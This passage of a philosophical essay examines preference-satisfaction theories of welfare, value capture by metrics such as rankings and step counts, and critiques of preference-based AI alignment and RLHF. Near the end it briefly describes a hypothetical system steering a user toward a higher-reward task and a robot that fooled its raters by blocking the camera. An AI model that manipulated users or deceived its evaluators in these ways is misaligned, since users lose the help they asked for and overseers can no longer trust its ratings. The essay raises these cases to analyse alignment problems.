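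### Preferences as evidence

Governments often use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a project is worthwhile. An analyst estimates how much each person would pay for the project's benefits, adds up the amounts and compares the total with the cost. As Hausman and McPherson (2009) explain in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, this method measures welfare by how well people's preferences are satisfied, and infers those preferences from what people are willing to pay.

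Suppose a town's water contains a harmless mineral. Each of the 10,000 residents would pay £30 for a filter that removes it, but only because they think it is poisonous. The total is £300,000 and the filter costs £200,000, so the analyst recommends the filter. It would give the residents peace of mind, but a leaflet could do that for much less.

Now suppose the council is deciding whether to save Erin's Wetlands. Erin would pay £5,000 to save them, although she is about to move abroad and will never see the egrets again. The analyst records this as a £5,000 benefit to Erin, but Erin wants the egrets to survive for their own sake.

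Hausman and McPherson conclude from these two problems, false belief and concern for something other than oneself, that welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences. They still partially defend welfare economics, arguing that it doesn't need a theory of well-being and only needs preferences to be evidence of welfare. Preferences are reliable evidence when people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well. Similarly, a doctor can treat a high thermometer reading as evidence of a fever without thinking that the fever consists in the reading.

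On this view, an analyst should trust some preferences more than others. Commuters know what an hour in traffic is like and want to avoid it for their own sakes, so what they would pay for a faster road is fairly good evidence of how much it would benefit them. The analyst should tell the townspeople about the mineral before asking them about the filter. She should also separate what Erin would pay to visit the Wetlands from what Erin would pay for the egrets to survive. The second amount may still bear on what the council should do, but it doesn't measure a benefit to Erin.

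Willingness to pay is another imperfect proxy. A rich man may offer more for a slightly quieter street than a poor woman can offer for medicine. Both prefer what is good for them, but the amounts don't show whose need is greater.

In the critical note *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Sarch (2015) objects that more work is needed to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough. This demand is reasonable, but awkward for a defence that was meant to do without a theory of well-being. To check a thermometer, we need some other way to tell who has a fever. Hausman and McPherson could answer that we often know someone is worse off without a theory of why, as when a person loses his teeth by brushing them too hard. That may be enough for clear cases, but probably not for deciding whether people are good judges of which career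 or town would suit them.

If preferences are evidence of welfare, Goodhart's law applies to them as well. An official whose job depends on satisfying people's preferences could succeed by persuading them to expect as little as Jayamma did at the brick kiln. Their satisfaction would then be poor evidence that they were doing well.

### Choices as evidence of informed preferences

Preference-satisfaction theorists reject the comparison with a thermometer. As *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* explains, they think that satisfying preferences constitutes welfare and is not merely evidence of it. But most of them count only informed preferences, which nobody can observe directly, so they too have to use proxies, such as what people choose and what they say they want. When Lonnie asks for milk, his request is a bad proxy for what he would want if he knew he was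 dehydrated.

What the proxy is supposed to measure therefore depends on how a theorist idealises preferences. A gambler may know the odds and still want to bet. If the theorist idealises his preferences only by adding information, his bets may accurately reflect his idealised preferences. If she also removes compulsions, the same bets may be evidence only of his compulsion, not of what he would prefer without it.

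Some behavioural economists hope to recover people's real preferences by removing the effects of their mistakes. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* calls this *preference purification* and argues that it assumes a rational agent inside each person, with stable preferences that human psychology distorts. Suppose a woman takes cake or fruit depending on which comes first on the counter, and has no false beliefs about either. Without the influence of the order, she may have no preference between them, in which case her choices would not be a noisy measure of a hidden preference.

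This criticism also applies to Hausman (2011), who rejects defining welfare in terms of preferences but has endorsed a form of purification. A preference theorist might reply that either dish is fine for the woman. That is plausible, but then a canteen that puts the fruit first can't claim to be giving her what she really wanted. An objective theorist can defend the canteen more simply by saying that fruit is better for her.

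### How a measure becomes a want

A person's preferences can also change because of the measure itself. When the couple on holiday gave up the opera for their step count, they may no longer have been pursuing steps for the sake of anything else. Nguyen's full definition of value capture has three parts:

1. A person or group has rich and subtle values, or is in the process of developing them.
2. Their surroundings offer an explicit version of some value, usually a simplified one.
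3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life.

The last condition excludes most of the ways we learn values from other people. For example, a friend taught Nguyen to hear what was thrilling in jazz, but over the years Nguyen developed his own taste.

His main example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the law school rankings of *US News and World Report*. Before the rankings, some American law schools specialised in research, some in corporate law and some in serving poor communities. Applicants had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most applicants wanted to attend the "best" school, meaning the highest-ranked one. The rankings depended most on new students' grades, their test scores and how many graduates found jobs. Schools that kept pursuing other missions fell in the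 rankings and lost applicants and donations, so most gave those missions up.

Nguyen distinguishes how the schools responded to rankings from how the applicants did. An administrator may chase a ranking only because her school would otherwise lose money. Some applicants also had a practical reason to care, since employers look at rankings. But according to Espeland and Sauder, most seemed to care about the rankings for their own sake. Governments have similarly competed to rise in the United Nations' Human Development Index, although doing so brought no concrete reward and its creators warned that the index was a gross simplification.

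Nguyen draws on the historian Theodore Porter to explain why such measures are simple. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and someone had to know the place to say how large it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, which makes it much easier for a distant government to use, but it doesn't show how many people the land can feed. A large institution needs measures that strangers can apply in the same way and add together, so it tends to leave out whatever takes local knowledge to judge, even if it has no wish to control anyone.

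People have several motives for adopting these measures as their own. Numbers are easy to take in, and psychologists have found that people are more inclined to believe what is easy to take in. A clear target is also pleasant, as in a game, where players know exactly what they are trying to do and how well they are doing it. It is also easier to tell a stranger that your school ranked tenth than to explain why you loved it.

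### What the captured person has lost

In ordinary proxy failure, people do badly by their own standards. For example, a man who counts his steps because he wants to be healthy has failed if he walks until he ruins his knees. But if he now wants only a high step count, he has succeeded by his own standards, and it is less obvious what has gone wrong.

Suppose a woman applying to law school wants to help immigrants. She can go to a school with an excellent immigration clinic or to one that ranks much higher but teaches mainly corporate law. The table shows how strongly she wants each, before and after she comes to care about the rankings for their own sake.

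| | School with the clinic | Higher-ranked school |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 9 | 5 |
| After | 4 | 9 |

Either way, if she gets the school she prefers at the time, she satisfies a desire of strength 9. A theorist who counts only her current preferences can't find any loss. He might also count her earlier preference, but people often give up childhood ambitions without being worse off. If she wishes she cared less about rankings, he might point to that. Neither answer helps with an applicant who was still working out what she wanted when she first saw the rankings, and who never had an earlier preference or regretted the new one. Nguyen counts such people as captured too.

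The loss is easier to name when someone keeps her old values but misapplies them. Nguyen imagines an academic who would still say that she cares about truth and understanding, but who judges her papers by how often people cite them. She still wants understanding, so even a theorist who counts only actual preferences can say that she is failing to get what she wants. But an economist who defines preferences by choices can't say this, because all the academic's choices favour citations.

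An idealised-preference theorist can ask what the law student would want for herself if she knew what each career would be like. This fits Nguyen's argument, which he bases on work by Elijah Millgram. People try out goals, notice whether they are interested or bored, and adjust the goals to suit them. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to advance through the standard grades of difficulty and was miserable. He then began to look for elegant climbs and do them with as much control as he could, and he came home happy. Nobody can adjust a Fitbit or a national ranking in this way, so a person who adopts one as a goal is likely to have a goal that doesn't suit her.

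But this depends on how the person would feel. Nguyen accepts that a captured person, such as someone who cares only about making money, can be energetic and wholehearted. If he would still want only money when fully informed, he is like the mathematician who counts grass, and the idealised theory implies that he has lost nothing. The theorist also has to decide whether to idealise the person as he was before the change or as he is after it, since the two might want different things even when fully informed.

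A fitting-attitude theorist can criticise the new desire regardless of how the person feels. A high rank is useful, so it is fitting to want it as a means, but not for its own sake. The pleasure of having a clear target may be a good reason to acquire the desire, but it is the wrong kind of reason, like the demon's threat. One difficulty is that chess players also seem to want checkmate, which has no value in itself. Perhaps most of them want it for the sake of a good game, in which case their desire is fitting. A player who no longer enjoyed chess and wanted only to raise her rating would be more like the law student.

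Objective theorists can say most directly what people lose. The couple missed the music and the company of their friends, and the student missed the chance to do work that mattered. They were mistaken to want the substitute, whether or not they noticed any difference. Such mistakes don't always make things worse. If the higher-ranked school also had the better clinic, the student would have gained by going there, even though the reason for choosing it was bad.

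Nguyen's view that people's values should suit their own personalities and circumstances doesn't count against the isomorphism thesis. The thesis allows everyone to prefer that each climber climbs in the way that suits him, just as it allows Erin to do fieldwork while Tammy sells houses.

### Metrics that improve what people want

Many people buy a Fitbit because they believe they should walk more, can't make themselves do it, and hope the device will change what they want. The game designer Jane McGonigal defends points and levels for this reason, and Nguyen agrees that they often work. If the wearer chose to be motivated in this way, it is hard to say that the device has undermined her autonomy, and Nguyen's argument doesn't depend on that claim. He also doesn't claim that value capture is always wrong. He thinks people gain efficiency from it but give up goals that fit them closely, and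 that they tend to notice only the gain.

For some purposes, a shared standard is worth adopting. Millions of people can't reduce carbon emissions together unless they agree on a precise target, and it matters little whether the target suits each person's personality. It is harder to see what anyone would gain from a shared standard for music or family life. Nguyen recommends what he calls value federalism, in which people pursue some values on a large scale and keep others for small communities or for themselves.

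Helping to choose the target doesn't solve the problem. Nguyen gives an example, slightly fictionalised from his own experience, in which humanities departments at his university joined together to resist budget cuts. They agreed to seek 5 per cent more posts and, over a longer period, a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen would also have liked to hire more creative people with more varied interests, but nobody could think of a way to track that over the years. The departments had set the targets themselves, but the group was too large and changeable to use a goal that it couldn't count.

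A metric can also improve the wants of someone who began with worse ones. Imagine that a man who cares only about television gets a Fitbit as a present, becomes obsessed with his step count, and after a year discovers that he likes hills. An objective theorist can say that his wants improved at each stage, even while he wanted only steps, if wanting steps brought him closer to things worth having. A theorist who counts only current preferences has as much trouble explaining this gain as the law student's loss. Nguyen can accept the example, because his definition applies only to people who have rich values or are developing them. But the example does mean that to tell whether a metric will do harm, we have to know what the person wanted before, as well as how simple the metric is.

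### Whether there is a true target

So far we have assumed that there is a fact about what each person wants, or would want on reflection. Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI safety, rejects this assumption in *Goodhart: Endgame*, the conclusion of his series *Reducing Goodhart*. He argues that people are physical systems, and nothing inside them is labelled as their values. A program that tries to learn a person's values by observing her must therefore decide what counts as part of her, which circumstances to observe her in, what to do when she says different things at different times, and how to extend the results to new situations. Several reasonable ways of making these choices give different answers, and even complete knowledge of her brain wouldn't show that one of them was uniquely correct.

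A simple calculation shows part of the problem. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the model that researchers most often use to infer preferences from choices. It allows people to make mistakes, but assumes that they make costly ones less often. The probability that a person chooses option *c* is proportional to

exp(β × *U*(*c*)),

where *U*(*c*) is the option's expected utility for her and β measures how reliably she chooses what she prefers. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always takes the better option.

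Suppose Ann chooses the opera over dinner three times out of four. The ratio of the two probabilities is 3, so β × (*U*(opera) − *U*(dinner)) must equal the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Her choices fit equally well whether β is 1 and the opera is better for her by 1.1, or β is 2 and the opera is better by 0.55. They fit just as well if β is −1 and the *dinner* is better by 1.1, in which case Ann tends to choose what she likes less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule out absurd ones like the last. We rule it out only because we already assume that people are roughly sensible.

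On the usual picture, which Steiner calls Absolute Goodhart, a person has one set of true values, and any proxy that misses them even slightly may lead to disaster when a powerful system maximises it. He thinks this picture works well enough in easy cases. For example, if trainers reward dolphins for each piece of rubbish they bring, the dolphins may learn to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. On every sensible interpretation, the trainers wanted a clean pool.

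For harder cases, Steiner proposes Relative Goodhart, which compares different interpretations of a person's values only with each other. On this view, a system can go wrong by interpreting people in a way they would object to, by settling conflicts between interpretations in a way they dislike, or by changing the world so much that it no longer makes sense to attribute preferences to people. Steiner thinks people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about how others should interpret them, should guide the choice between interpretations. A program would have to infer these too, which makes the method circular, but he finds that acceptable.

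An early reader of the series objected that Steiner had shown only that people's values are hard to infer, not that they don't exist. Steiner answered that he was mostly arguing against judging an AI system by comparing its results with a person's actual utility function. The reader replied that Steiner was still conflating two complaints, that the comparison is wrong and that it is too difficult to make. I think the objection is right about Ann, because the strange third interpretation gives us no reason to doubt that she likes opera. It is less convincing about the woman at the canteen counter, because more information might not settle what she values.

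The same reader pointed out that arguments from Goodhart's law don't need true values. They show that proxies can fail even in the most favourable case, where there is a definite target, and things are unlikely to be easier without one. We can go a little further with Neth's condition of Actual Balance, which requires only an order of value. Suppose there are several reasonable interpretations of what the couple with the Fitbits want, and all of them rank any holiday without art below the holiday as it was at the start. If maximising steps would eliminate art, as in Neth's model, then it makes things worse on every interpretation. We can then say that the proxy has failed without deciding which interpretation is correct, though there is no answer in cases where the interpretations disagree.

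In the comments on the concluding post, another reader questioned Steiner's advice to keep the world within familiar limits, because sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if we want AI systems to invent new technologies. Steiner had said that he wouldn't trust his own judgement of situations that someone had chosen because they mislead it. The reader agreed that such situations are a serious problem, but said that a system also has to deal with situations that are merely new, and that the advice isn't much help there. Steiner also contrasts his approach with that of Armstrong, who agrees that human preferences are underdetermined but thinks an AI system should still end up with a single utility function, because that would make it stable on reflection.

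An objective theorist can accept everything Steiner says about inferring wants, since on an objective theory what is good for someone doesn't depend on what she is inferred to want. But if there are several equally good ways to work out what someone would want on reflection, a preference-satisfaction theory may not determine which of two lives is better for her. The preference-satisfaction theorist could treat the results as Rabinowicz treats permissible rankings, and call one life better only when all of them rank it higher.

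### Systems trained on people's preferences

Companies that build chatbots face this problem in practice. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two answers is better. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their verdicts, usually with the formula for Ann's choices. The company then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

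Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that the theory behind such methods is wrong. They call it preferentist, and describe it as a cluster of four claims:

- People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and we should design and assess AI systems by this standard.
- A system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
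- A system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Against the first claim, they argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values. Someone choosing between a democratic country where she may be poor and a secure one without political freedom has to weigh very different things, and may be unable to rank the two. A utility function can't represent this lack of a ranking. A system that assigned numbers to the two countries might steer her towards one before she had made up her mind.

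Part of their objection to the second claim is that coherent preferences can be preferences for anything, as Ben's love of the car park illustrated. They also describe what a system might do if it cared about its total reward. If it earned 5 for helping with a difficult contract and 9 for summarising a letter, it would gain 4 by persuading the user to ask for a summary instead. They suggest designing systems with no preference between tasks, but say it is unclear how to do this on a large scale.

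The third claim faces a problem when people's preferences change. If someone's preferences change because she has learned something, a system can aim at what she would want if she were better informed. But preferences also drift, or change as people adapt to bad circumstances or take up a new way of life, and the later preferences needn't be better informed than the earlier ones. A system that satisfied whatever a person currently wanted might do so by changing what she wanted.

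Defenders of the fourth claim often cite a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If everyone's preferences obey the axioms for gambles, the system's do too, and the system prefers one gamble to another whenever everybody does, then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions. But the farmers in Broome's valley unanimously preferred the worse outcome, which shows why we might resist requiring the system to follow unanimous preferences outside the theorem's idealised setting.

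Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards that suit its role and that the people it affects agree on. A good assistant allows for uncertainty about what its user wants, and doesn't present hard choices as if they had obvious answers. It considers the values behind a request, and may refuse to harm other people. Suppose the couple with the Fitbits ask an assistant to cancel their trip to the opera because they are short of steps. A system that matched their current preferences would cancel it. A good assistant might first remind them how much they had looked forward to going, and then do as they asked.

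They also think that reinforcement learning from human feedback already works more like this than its usual description suggests. The people who compare answers usually judge things like how well a response follows its instructions, rather than reporting what they would like for themselves. These are judgements of attributive goodness, like calling a toaster good as a toaster, not of value simpliciter or of what is good for the user. So the comparisons are evidence about a standard, much as preferences are evidence about welfare for Hausman and McPherson, and in both cases we have to ask when the evidence is reliable.

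This gives preference learning a modest defence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that it can be adequate for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a journey, where people are willing to trade cost against quality or time against comfort. They also recognise that a utility function is compact, while a complete list of someone's comparisons would be enormous and give little guidance in a new situation. Any replacement would need the same advantage. They present their own proposals as a research programme, not a decisive case.

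Some later work tries to improve what systems learn from preferences. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) approaches the problem through causation. This matters if, for example, people tend to choose longer answers. They may like length itself, or they may like thoroughness, which usually takes more words. A system that learns to favor length when people want thoroughness will pad its answers. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) is about another confusion, similar to the couple's. A system that learns that someone wants steps, but not that she wants them for her health, may pursue them when they no longer do her any good. Both mistakes are possible even if preferences are the right target.

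Others want a different target for alignment. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes "thick models of value" to align institutions as well as AI systems. In August 2026, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* still described preferentism as the dominant technical approach, and objected that current methods treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging even when their designers set out to respect many points of view.

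*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their dealings with AI systems. If so, we can't tell from a high rate of satisfaction whether a system serves people or has taught them to want what it provides. A preference theorist may answer that we should count only the preferences people would have without manipulation, but she then needs a way to distinguish manipulation from teaching, which also changes preferences. A fitting-attitude theorist can ask whether the new preferences are fitting. That is different from asking whether they came from manipulation, since a system could manipulate someone into loving good music, and that love would still be fitting.

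The most direct attack is *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), which argues that AI should not follow aggregated human preferences. It claims that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often lead societies towards dysfunction and collapse. If so, this is a serious objection to satisfying preferences as they are. But aspirations are also things people want. Someone who favours aspirations must either say how to idealise people's preferences or appeal to a standard that doesn't depend on preferences. An objective theorist has such a standard, but would still have to persuade people who disagree about what is good.

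A better target also wouldn't remove the need for a proxy. A system meant to be helpful still has to learn what helpfulness is, often from people's ratings, and it may find ways to earn high ratings without helping. Steiner mentions an experiment in which people tried to train a robot to pick up a ball. It learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera, which fooled the people watching. They knew what they wanted the robot to do, but they couldn't tell from the camera's view that it hadn't done it.
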